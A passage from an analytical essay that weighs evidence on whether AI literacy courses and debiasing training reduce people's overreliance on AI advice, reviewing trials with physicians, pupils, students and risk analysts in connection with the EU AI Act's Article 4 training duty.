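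The Commission justified not comparing alternatives in its explanatory memorandum, which described the amendments as technical and said there were no policy options it could "meaningfully" test in an impact assessment. This was wrong for Article 4, as Parliament's proportionate duty and the final compromise both show. The Commission could also have considered exempting small firms, or replacing the "sufficient level" with a short list of things staff must know about the systems they use. A list that included the system's known errors would have been less vague than the old duty and would have focused training on the knowledge most likely to help an employee decide when to doubt the system.

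## Does training change what people do when the system is wrong?

The institutions that argued over Article 4 cited no test of how trained people make decisions, but researchers have run several. A good test would compare trained people with untrained people and give both groups a mix of correct and incorrect advice. The best-known recent trial had no untrained group.

### Physicians after 20 hours of training

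Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the course covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial's registry entry, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, also required hands-on practice, and the training as a whole went far beyond what Article 4 requires of a bank.

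Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside ordinary medical resources. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw versions in which the researchers had planted errors for three cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had seen which version. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps.

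Physicians offered unaltered ChatGPT advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those offered advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for the first group. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants in each group used it, NEJM Clinician reports. If the planted errors did no harm on the three unaltered cases, the adjusted gap implies an average loss of about 28 points on the other three.

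The result suggests that a literacy course is not enough. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because everyone in the trial had taken it. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course nearly halved the loss, but if they would have lost 14, it had no effect. Adding 44 untrained physicians would have allowed the trial to measure the course's effect to within about 8 points either way, roughly enough to tell those two possibilities apart. The later nudge trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also had no untrained group.

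The choice of comparison group is another problem. That group received good advice, so on three cases the other group lost the benefit of good advice as well as receiving bad advice. An earlier trial in Pakistan suggests how large that benefit may be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training diagnosed up to six cases, some with a language model and some without. Access to the model raised their scores by 27.5 points. If a physician in the later trial had spotted and ignored all three planted errors and done as well as a colleague without a model, she would still have lost about 27.5 points on half of her cases, or roughly 14 points overall.

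That accounts for the whole measured gap. The close match is partly luck, since scores with good advice differed between the trials and the cases may have differed too. But it means the 14 points do not measure the size of the physicians' automation bias. Some physicians probably did adopt the errors. To find out how many, the researchers would have needed a third group without ChatGPT, or a count of how often the planted diagnoses appeared in the answers.

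Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu make a different objection, that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who reads a mistaken referral letter will also do worse than one who reads a correct letter. This is a fair point about the psychology, because the trial did not present the same errors under a colleague's name. It matters less for an overseer's duties, since the bank needs its employee to catch a wrong refusal whether she defers only to computers or to any written advice. But it affects what a course should teach. If the problem is deference to plausible information, explaining how language models work is unlikely to help much, and practice in checking claims might help more.

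Trained physicians seem to have done worse because of bad advice in the later trial, but in the earlier one they seem to have left good advice unused. There, the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

### A four-minute text for school pupils

A much smaller course did have an untrained comparison group. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The full text explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text statistically, described its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips for using it. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The control text was only a general introduction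 and took 0.9 minutes.

The pupils then solved eight mathematical puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were right, and the other four looked plausible but contained errors that a careful reader could find. Pupils first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they declined, they chose from four other options.

| | Full text (19 pupils) | Control text (17 pupils) |
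|---|---|---|
| Overreliance: accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Under-reliance: rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The fall in overreliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in underreliance was. Without the text, pupils accepted right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With it, the difference was 14 points. Pupils who had the text were more suspicious and slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, much like the bank employee after the general warning.

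The first of these results is very weak evidence because the study had only 36 pupils. Pupils varied widely, and each saw only four wrong answers, so a single decision changed a pupil's overreliance by 25 percentage points. The difference between the groups was less than a third of a puzzle per pupil. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13.

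For the experiment to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the text would have had to reduce overreliance by about 29 points, from 56 per cent to 27 per cent. Few people would expect so large an effect from four minutes' reading. If the true reduction was 7 points, the experiment had only about a one in ten chance of detecting it, and a reliable test would have needed around 500 pupils. The paper's title claims more than the evidence supports, because the pupils' data are compatible with a useful reduction, no effect or some harm.

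The under-reliance result is firmer, but its interval is also wide, from 2 to 33 points, and the design may exaggerate the harm. Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the later options so that pupils could not reject it automatically and then solve the puzzle themselves. This meant that a pupil who declined a right answer to check it could not choose it later. At the bank, an employee who doubts a correct refusal can read the file and then confirm the refusal.

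Pupils who read the text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, which Puppart and Aru suggest they may have known already. The text did not make them think for longer before deciding. It is also unclear whether more time would have solved the problem, because pupils who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over right answers rejected more of them.

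### What the shift does to total errors

Half of ChatGPT's answers in the experiment were wrong, which is convenient for measurement but unlike most systems that an organisation would pay for. The effect of the text on total errors depends heavily on this proportion. If a person who accepts a wrong answer makes an error, and so does a person who rejects a right one, then

errors = (share of AI answers that are right × under-reliance) + (share that are wrong × overreliance).

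If an AI answered 100 questions and got 95 right, readers of the control text would reject 19.1 per cent of the right answers (18.2 errors) and accept 55.9 per cent of the wrong ones (2.8 errors), making 21 errors in total. Readers of the full text would reject 35.0 right answers and accept 2.4 wrong ones, making about 37 errors. They would avoid less than half an error by accepting fewer wrong answers, but add nearly 17 by rejecting more right ones.

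| AI answers that are right | Errors per 100, control text | Errors per 100, full text |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 45 | 45 |
| 50% | 38 | 43 |
| 80% | 26 | 39 |
| 95% | 21 | 37 |

The text raised under-reliance by 17.7 points and lowered overreliance by 7.2, so the two changes would cancel out only if the AI were right about 29 per cent of the time, and nobody would buy a system that inaccurate. At 95 per cent accuracy, anyone who accepted every answer would make five errors in 100, far fewer than either group.

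Even this calculation favours the text in one respect, because it treats every rejected wrong answer as a corrected error. The pupils rejected 69 wrong answers but solved only 22 of those puzzles correctly. If only a third of rejections fix the error, the break-even accuracy falls to about 11 per cent.

Even if the text's true effects lie at the most favourable ends of both confidence intervals (a 27-point fall in overreliance and a 2-point rise in under-reliance), the break-even accuracy is about 92 per cent, and the text still causes slightly more errors than it prevents when the AI is 95 per cent accurate. But this calculation assumes that pupils would behave the same way with a much better AI, which is doubtful, since people who see it get most answers right would probably reject fewer of them. It also assumes that pupils can't return to an answer they have rejected, as was the case in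 the study.

The text could still reduce overall harm if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. With the measured averages and an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, it would have to be about 47 times as harmful. That may be true in some cases, such as screening where a wrong "no" leads to a death and a wrong "yes" leads to a second scan, but it is not true of lending.

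The arithmetic applies to any training. When an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so a one-point rise in under-reliance cancels a 19-point fall in overreliance. At the bank, where 80 per cent of the proposed refusals are right, the ratio is four to one. Even a little general distrust can therefore cancel the benefit of a course for people who oversee accurate systems. The course has to teach them how to check answers, because a person who checks a right answer can still accept it.

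### Short texts with better results

Puppart and Aru summarise two earlier experiments in which a short text helped. Chiang and Yin (2021) warned participants that an AI performs worse on data unlike what it has seen before, which significantly reduced overreliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) gave university students a five-minute text on AI literacy and found that it reduced both overreliance and under-reliance.

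The under-reliance results conflict with the Estonian one, but the overreliance results don't really, because a study of 36 pupils can rule out so little. Puppart and Aru point out that the earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. The content of the training may matter too. Chiang and Yin's warning covered when to be suspicious, as a lesson on settled debts would, while much of the Estonian text covered how ChatGPT works and how to write prompts. This is only a guess, since nobody has compared the texts on the same task.

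Surveys of what people already know look more encouraging than the trials, but they are weaker evidence. In a study of antidepressant choices that Puppart and Aru cite, clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Familiarity may not explain the difference, because clinicians who study machine learning in their own time probably differ from their colleagues in other ways. Choosing the recommended treatment is also not a mistake when the recommendation is good.

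### A workshop with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a more substantial intervention, a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15 in a French school. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Pupils spent much of the time practising. The class discussed common faults in chatbot answers, then small groups received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

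Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems on subjects the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so they tended to produce generic or incomplete answers, but nobody told the pupils this. A control group that had not attended a workshop did the same problems.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
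|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils from the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Acceptance of incomplete prompts fell about three times as far as acceptance of good ones, and the fall for good prompts was small enough to be chance. This is a better pattern than in the Estonian experiment, where acceptance of right answers fell more than twice as far as acceptance of wrong ones. Rejecting a good prompt also did not seem to hurt the workshop pupils, whereas control pupils who rejected one usually replaced it with something worse.

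The finding about follow-up questions is probably the most useful one for anyone designing a course. A pupil who asks another question has neither accepted nor rejected the answer. Among workshop pupils, those who asked more follow-up questions after an incomplete prompt tended to write better final answers. This was not true in the control group, perhaps because those pupils asked worse questions. Clerc and colleagues could not check this because they did not collect the conversations.

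This study is limited evidence for three reasons. The school's timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and less keen pupils may have been more likely to miss it. The analysis also treats pupils as independent, although whole classes went into one group or the other, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The difference in follow-up questions is large enough that it would probably remain statistically significant after correcting for this, but the one-point difference in scores might not.

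These are also not measures of automation bias in the strict sense. An incomplete prompt is a poor suggestion about what to ask, rather than a bad answer such as a wrong refusal. The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers come closer, but the study does not report how often they adopted wrong answers as their own.

The Estonian pupils felt better informed, but their opinions of their own knowledge of AI had no relation to their scores (the correlation was 0.01). A bank that evaluates a course by asking staff how well informed they now feel would therefore learn very little.

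### Adults in two studies from 2026

Trials with adults are scarce, and those from 2026 address slightly different questions. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, recruited American adults through a crowdsourcing site and analysed results from 274 of them. Half played a tutorial in which they acted as a language model in training, predicting the next word and choosing between possible answers. The tutorial included examples of persuasion and manipulation. The others watched a video on the history of AI. An AI agent then tried to get both groups to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason or pick a featured hotel.

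The tutorial cut the agent's odds of success by 42 per cent. If half of the control group had given in to the agent, for example, 37 per cent of the tutorial group would have done so. The confidence interval runs from a 4 per cent reduction to a 65 per cent reduction, so the true effect could be trivial.

The experiment by Fan and colleagues was properly randomised and its tutorial changed behaviour, but it is hard to say whether the change was an improvement. The agent persuaded tutorial participants less often in all three situations, including the request for an established children's charity, where giving is not an error. Among people who paid, those from the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the pointless request, which hints that they distinguished between the two. But this comparison includes only people the agent had persuaded, and they may have been different kinds of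 people in the two groups. The tutorial and the test also took place in one sitting.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was an improvement.

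On balance the chatbot helped, especially students whose initial answers were weakest. It still misled one student in seven despite the lecture, but without a comparison group that had no lecture, nobody can say how many students the lecture protected. The study does show how a course can reveal these errors. Because the students gave their own answers before consulting the chatbot, a teacher can discuss the 26 cases with them afterwards, as Hayden and colleagues recommend.

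Neither study observed people doing their own jobs. The physicians in Pakistan are closer to an overseer at a bank, but their trial had no untrained group. Randomised comparisons of a warning with something more, in a job that involves watching a machine, come from automation research that predates chatbots.

### Telling people that the machine can fail

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and waypoints on a simulated flight. Half had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges were always accurate. It was therefore obvious that they should follow the gauges when the two conflicted.

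The aid contradicted the instruments six times, and the students followed it 3.9 of those times on average. Only one student never followed it, and nearly a quarter followed it every time. The aid also failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it.

The students remembered the warning. When Skitka asked them afterwards how reliable the aid was, they estimated about 82 per cent. It had been right 94 per cent of the time, so they underestimated it and still followed its advice. Every student with an aid had received the warning, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the warning helped a little. But the experiment is strong evidence that people can be suitably doubtful of a system and still fail to act on that doubt. The students were also steering with a joystick throughout, which fits the view that automation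 bias comes partly from divided attention.

A more specific warning worked better in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working alone and in crews of two under different instructions. Training that explained automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either.

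Explaining automation bias to people seems to reduce some errors, but which kind is unsettled. It might plausibly reduce only commission errors, since a wrong instruction on the screen gives a person something to suspect, while a missing alarm gives her nothing. But in related experiments with students and professional pilots, training about the bias reduced omission errors among the students.

Both results are further evidence that the conclusion against training in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* was too absolute. A course that removed a third of an overseer's errors would be worth paying for even if it didn't eliminate the bias.

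### Letting people see it fail

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology went further and let people experience the failures, in experiments that simulated the air supply in a spacecraft cabin. An automated aid raises the alarm when something breaks, names the cause and proposes a repair. The operator can check all of this against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but has to click on each reading to see it while doing two other small tasks.

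In the experiment most directly about training, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some operators to wrong diagnoses during training and only told others that the aid might fail. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, cite it as evidence that this experience makes operators less complacent. Operators who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. Better checking should reduce commission errors, because people who followed wrong diagnoses tended to be the ones who had checked least, but it does not guarantee that an operator will recognise an error.

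In the same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* tested the other kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. The experimenters told all 23 engineering students in the analysis that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. For the rest, it worked perfectly. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and, at the end, gave one wrong diagnosis.

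| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14 | 19 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three in four | about three in four |

The groups differed hugely at the first omission error, even allowing for their size of about a dozen each. The difference vanished at the second missed alarm, because by then the students who had only been warned had met a real failure and learned from it what the others had learned in training. Learning this way may be tolerable in a simulator, where the trouble soon shows on the instruments. But at the bank, the employee who approves a loan on inadequate payslips may not learn of the mistake until the borrower defaults a year later, if at all.

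In the last row, about three-quarters of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, even though all of them had already worked through two missed alarms. They had learned that the aid could fail to raise an alarm, but did not conclude that it could also give a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues regard this as reasonable in principle, since one function can be less reliable than another. But it means that a course has to include each kind of failure that people are meant to catch.

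In 2010, Reichenbach and colleagues ran a larger test of commission errors with 88 engineering students. All of the students first learned to diagnose faults without the aid and passed a test of this. The researchers told them all that the aid was reliable but imperfect, and that they should always cross-check it. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one used to test for commission errors.

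Of the 44 students who had not previously experienced a failure, nine (20 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two (5 per cent) of the 44 who had. The effect appears large, but it rests on the errors of 11 people, and one more error in the experienced group would have made the difference statistically insignificant. The result does agree with the finding on missed alarms. Both experiments make the comparison that matters for a training duty, because every participant had received the warning and only some had experienced a failure.

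Reichenbach and colleagues also followed two of the groups over 20 correct diagnoses. Trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about that long to recover. Students who had met a failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, against 92 per cent for the others, and kept this up for the whole two-hour session. They continued to check the aid even after their trust recovered, which is close to ideal behaviour for the employee at the bank.

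Practice of this kind has a limit. Of the 11 students who made the error, six had not looked at all the necessary readings, four had looked at everything but could not correctly recall what they had seen, and one had seen and remembered the contradictory evidence but followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason. More checking can help the first six, but it would not obviously help someone who already opens the file, skims the letter about the settled debt and clicks "confirm".

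### What practice adds to instruction

The evidence favours practice with failures over instruction alone, though by less than the raw percentages suggest. The two Berlin experiments that report error figures were small, used students on a simulator, and tested them within hours of training. Neither reports how often participants rejected correct diagnoses, so the calculation made for the pupils cannot be repeated for these students. If experiencing a failure also made the students reject correct diagnoses, the benefit could disappear with an accurate system.

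There is some reason to think this would not happen. In the simulator, an operator could settle any doubt by looking at the readings, and the students responded to failure by looking at more of them. The Estonian pupils had no such readings and could check ChatGPT's answer only by solving the puzzle, which they mostly got wrong when they tried. Practice may therefore have looked better partly because it was tested on a task where checking was possible. A refusal based on a settled debt is like the simulator task, because the overseer can check the letter in the file. Practice would probably help less with a refusal based on a vague judgement of the applicant's "stability", which is more like the puzzle.

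What people practise also matters. The physicians' course included hands-on work with a language model, but using a tool that generally works is practice in relying on it. The workshop pupils spent their time judging answers and deciding what to do next. The students in Berlin encountered particular failures and improved only at catching those.

The bank's practice files with planted errors should include applications that the system wrongly left unmarked as well as wrong refusals, since experience of one fault does little to prepare reviewers for the other. Reviewers should also find out which correct proposals they overturned, because otherwise the easiest way to do well is to distrust everything. Most of the system's proposals in the exercise should be right, because a reviewer who practises on files where half are wrong may reasonably expect the same error rate in her real work. Two failures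 in ten were enough in one Berlin experiment, and a single failure was enough in the other.

Reviewers still need instruction. A reviewer who hasn't been told that the system reads only the credit record will not know what a check consists of. The Berlin students spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand before they used the aid, and without that training their checking would have been worthless. But the students in Skitka's experiment knew that the aid was fallible and which instruments to believe, and they still followed it two times in three. A course that teaches only these facts omits the part that seems to change what people do.

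## Does debiasing training last, and does it carry over to other tasks?

The Berlin students took their final test within hours of training, but a bank needs its reviewers to catch wrong refusals months later, in real files rather than training exercises. Psychologists have long doubted that debiasing training can achieve this. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who thought that very long training might help people to reason when something prompts them, but said that "the world doesn't provide cues."

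Critics of training often argue that its effects on automation bias fade and do not carry over to tasks unlike those in the course, although nearly all the evidence on these points comes from studies of other biases.

### What a strict review left standing

Korteling and colleagues searched for experiments that had properly tested either claim. For retention, they kept to their 14-day minimum. For far transfer, people had to behave better in a realistic setting without knowing anyone was measuring their bias. The reviewers did not count new questions in the same style as the training, or people's own reports of whether the course had changed their decisions, as tests of far transfer.

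The search produced 52 articles after the reviewers removed duplicates. They excluded 29 that did not properly examine a measure against a cognitive bias, six that tested only near transfer, and five that tested neither retention nor transfer. The remaining 12 articles described 17 experiments. All 12 tested retention, but only one tested far transfer.

Retention was fairly good. Eleven of the 12 articles examined computer games or videos, and in most of them the games still reduced bias at the last test, usually 8 or 12 weeks later. Videos generally did worse, though in one experiment the games had lost their advantage over videos after 12 weeks. In another, a slideshow and a game each lost much of their effect within four weeks, but the effect lasted in people who had received both.

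Korteling and colleagues still found insufficient evidence that such training would substantially improve decisions in real life. Most of the articles covered the same six biases, chosen for their relevance to military intelligence analysis. The reviewers also thought useful evidence would need follow-ups of at least a year. They suspect that biases come partly from how the brain is built, so training may teach a "trick" for one kind of problem without changing the underlying tendency.

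This conclusion is fair about transfer but rather pessimistic about retention, since most of the effects that researchers followed up had lasted. Without year-long studies, it is uncertain whether the effects last that long, but the lack of such studies doesn't show that they disappear.

Automation bias is not among the 14 biases in the review's table. This may be partly because Korteling and colleagues searched for "debiasing" and "bias mitigation", while researchers who study automation often write about complacency or misuse. But the main experiments on practice with a fallible system would not have met the two-week requirement anyway, since even the French pupils in the chatbot workshop were tested after only two days.

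### How much remains after weeks and months

Two of the 17 experiments come from *Debiasing Decisions*. Morewedge and colleagues tested people for three biases, then had them play a computer game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. Participants took similar tests immediately afterward and online 8 or 12 weeks later. Both the game and the video explained the biases and suggested ways to avoid them. The game also led players to commit the biases while solving a mystery, showed them how biased they had been and gave them practice problems.

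The researchers separately tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. The table shows how much bias fell and how much this knowledge improved, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Training and delay | Fall in bias at once | Fall in bias later | Knowledge gained at once | Knowledge gain left later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, 8 weeks | 46% | 35% | 23 | 12 |
| Video, 8 weeks | 19% | 20% | 34 | 15 |
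| Game, 12 weeks | 32% | 24% | 27 | 15 |
| Video, 12 weeks | 26% | 19% | 35 | 13 |

About three-quarters of the games' effect remained after two or three months, but knowledge faded much faster. People who watched the videos could identify the biases better at first than people who played the games, but they were more biased, and within three months they had lost more than half of what they had learned. Whether an employee can define automation bias may therefore be a poor guide to whether she checks her files properly. A bank that tests its course with a quiz on definitions would not be measuring whether the course had improved her checking.

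Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. The game taught only three of the six forms of it in the test, but after eight weeks players had improved on the other three too. This is near transfer, because all the questions were still part of a test about bias.

Everyone in the experiments received some training, which is an important weakness because people may improve just by taking similar tests repeatedly. Korteling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than straight afterwards. That improvement was smaller than the one the games produced, but repeated testing could also explain some of the apparent retention in *Debiasing Decisions*. About one in five participants also missed the follow-up.

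A large study in Spanish schools did have an untrained group. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) tested a lesson meant to reduce causal illusions, which are beliefs that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. Instructors gave pupils a metal ring and told them it improved physical and mental performance. After exercises that lacked a proper comparison, 90 per cent of pupils in the main study thought the ring worked at least a little. The instructors then revealed the deception and explained how a fair test would have exposed it.

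Pupils next played a doctor testing a drug on 40 imaginary patients, who recovered equally often with and without it. Those who had attended the lesson rated this useless drug as less effective than other pupils did. Both groups gave similar ratings to a second drug that worked, so the lesson had not just made pupils sceptical of everything.

Six months later, 353 pupils did an equivalent task about injections that were supposed to make aliens harmless. Martínez and colleagues report that 51 per cent of the original effect remained. The lesson had also changed how pupils gathered evidence. Straight afterwards, trained pupils gave the useless drug to 53 per cent of patients, against 66 per cent in the untrained group, so they saw more often what happened without it. After six months the figures were 60 and 66 per cent, which means about two-fifths of this change was left. Gathering evidence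 is the part of the task that most resembles opening a file at the bank, and the lesson's effect on it seems to have faded at least as much as its effect on pupils' judgements.

Suppose a specific lesson in March cuts the employee's overreliance from 60 to 35 per cent, as in the invented figures, and the improvement fades at the same rate as the pupils' ratings. By September she would wrongly confirm about 47 per cent of the bad refusals, many more than just after the lesson but still fewer than if she had never taken it.

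The effects of longer training may last longer. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) followed American undergraduates for 16 months after a semester-long course. The teacher introduced each rule of reasoning, such as ignoring money one has already spent and cannot recover, with an easy case. Students committed to each rule, then spent the rest of the semester working out for themselves which rule applied in a mix of harder cases. At the end, they and students in other philosophy courses rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason).

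Among students who answered every survey, those who took the course rated a bad argument based on money already spent at 1.5 at the end of the semester and 1.9 after 16 months. The other students rated it 5.4 and then 4.2. For the four biases that the course reduced, the later gap between the groups was 38 to 86 per cent of the gap at the end of the semester. These percentages show only roughly how much the effect faded, because the last survey used different questions.

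Bishop and colleagues also included two reasonable arguments, to check whether students had merely learned to object. After 16 months, students who had taken the course rated these 0.5 and 0.7 points lower than the other students did, and the bad arguments 1.1 to 2.6 points lower. They had mostly learned to tell the arguments apart, but had perhaps also become a little more suspicious in general. Even slight general suspicion could lead staff at a bank to reject correct outputs from an accurate system.

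The main weakness is the sample, because students chose their own courses and only 94 of the 397 answered the last survey, including 28 from the critical thinking course. One of the researchers taught that course, and the surveys all had the same format, which may have reminded students of what they had learned. The study still makes it hard to claim that the effects of training always fade within weeks, but few employers would pay for a semester-long course.

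### A test that nobody announced

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) is the only study of far transfer in Korteling's review. It used one of the games from *Debiasing Decisions*, which HEC Paris, a business school, offered its students as free training in managerial decisions. The students chose their own session from a 20-day schedule. In one of their ordinary classes, they solved a business case that had no visible connection with the game. Some had already played the game and others had not.

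In the case, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day, when the engine may fail. Withdrawing is expensive, and the story makes racing attractive. A graph of the temperatures at which engines failed looks inconclusive on its own. The student has to compare it with a second graph, of the races without failures, to see that the engine is almost certain to fail. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

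In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2 per cent of the 108 students who had not yet trained chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had. The article first reported this as a 29 per cent reduction, a figure repeated in the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*. The abstract on the journal's page now gives 19 per cent, which is correct because the difference of 13.4 percentage points is 19 per cent of 72.2.

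The training seems to have changed the decisions of about 13 students in every 100, with a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, of 2 to 25. Korteling and colleagues instead took the 19 per cent to be the share of students whose training had transferred, and considered it too low to be substantial. Thirteen in 100 would be a good result for an hour and a half of training, but 2 in 100 would hardly be noticeable.

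The students were not randomly assigned to sessions, so keener or more careful students may have trained earlier. Those who had trained did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The effect remained significant after adjusting for these scores and for grades, which makes it less likely that differences between the students explain the effect, but doesn't rule that explanation out.

The study is also weaker evidence of retention than it first appears. Sellier and colleagues compared students who trained up to 11 days before the case with those who trained 43 to 52 days before it, and found no significant difference. But they also report results for students who trained within three days of the case, so the first group can be divided further.

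| Time between training and case | Students | Chose to race |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet trained | 108 | 72% |
| Up to 3 days | 50 | 48% |
| 4 to 11 days | 75 | 63% |
| 43 to 52 days | 57 | 63% |

The benefit was largest, at 24 percentage points, among students who had only just played the game. The 132 who had trained earlier chose to race 9 percentage points less often than untrained students, but this difference could be chance (the interval runs from 21 points less often to 3 points more often). The rise after the first three days could also be chance, and it may partly reflect differences between the classes, since they did the case on different dates. The table is compatible with an effect that lasted seven weeks and with one that mostly disappeared after a few days.

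Sellier and colleagues found that, in their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.4 on average, compared with 2.1), but not significantly more arguments against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, the crucial evidence. Students may have come up with these reasons after deciding. But if the reasons are accurate, the game made students less eager to defend the tempting choice without making them better at finding what was wrong with it. A reviewer at the bank needs that second skill to find the letter about the settled debt.

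### The average effect, and an experiment with professionals

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Across the 41 trials that measured how likely students were to commit biases, the average improvement was g = 0.26, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.39.

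The number g is the difference between the trained and untrained averages, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.26 means that the average trained student is less biased than about 60 in 100 untrained students, compared with 50 if training had no effect. For an employee who confirms 60 per cent of wrong refusals, a shift of the same size would reduce that share to about 50 per cent, or from 24 to 20 of the 40 wrong refusals in a month.

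That improvement would justify a cheap course, but the true average may be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and they found some sign that disappointing results had gone unpublished. The average also doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. The researchers left open whether the learning carries over beyond the classroom and called for research on real decisions.

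The meta-analysis is hard to reconcile with the more optimistic experiments. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account of the project, describes confirmation bias as almost impossible to reduce through education. Yet the game reduced that bias in both *Debiasing Decisions* and the Paris study. *Debiasing Decisions* had no untrained group, which may have inflated its results. Games may also work better than most teaching, since the same account reports that they outperformed lectures and that the key seemed to be making decisions and getting immediate feedback. This is consistent with the Berlin experiments on practice with failures.

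Most of this research used students, and professionals might be harder to train. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested debiasing training on more than half of the people who assess national risks, such as floods and terrorism, for one European government. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture and a group exercise on the motor-racing case that Sellier and colleagues had used as their test.

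Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts after the training in the 56 analysts who completed both questionnaires and in 116 master's students. It fell on questions about national risk as well as on general ones. The analysts started out less biased than the students. Nearly half of the analysts already knew something about cognitive biases, compared with a tenth of the students, but this knowledge did not significantly predict how biased participants were before the training.

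Experienced people responded to the training as well as students did, which is encouraging. But Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave the second questionnaire straight after the training, so the experiment did not test whether the improvement lasts. The questions also resembled those in the first questionnaire. There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with the questionnaire.

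### Skills that people seldom use

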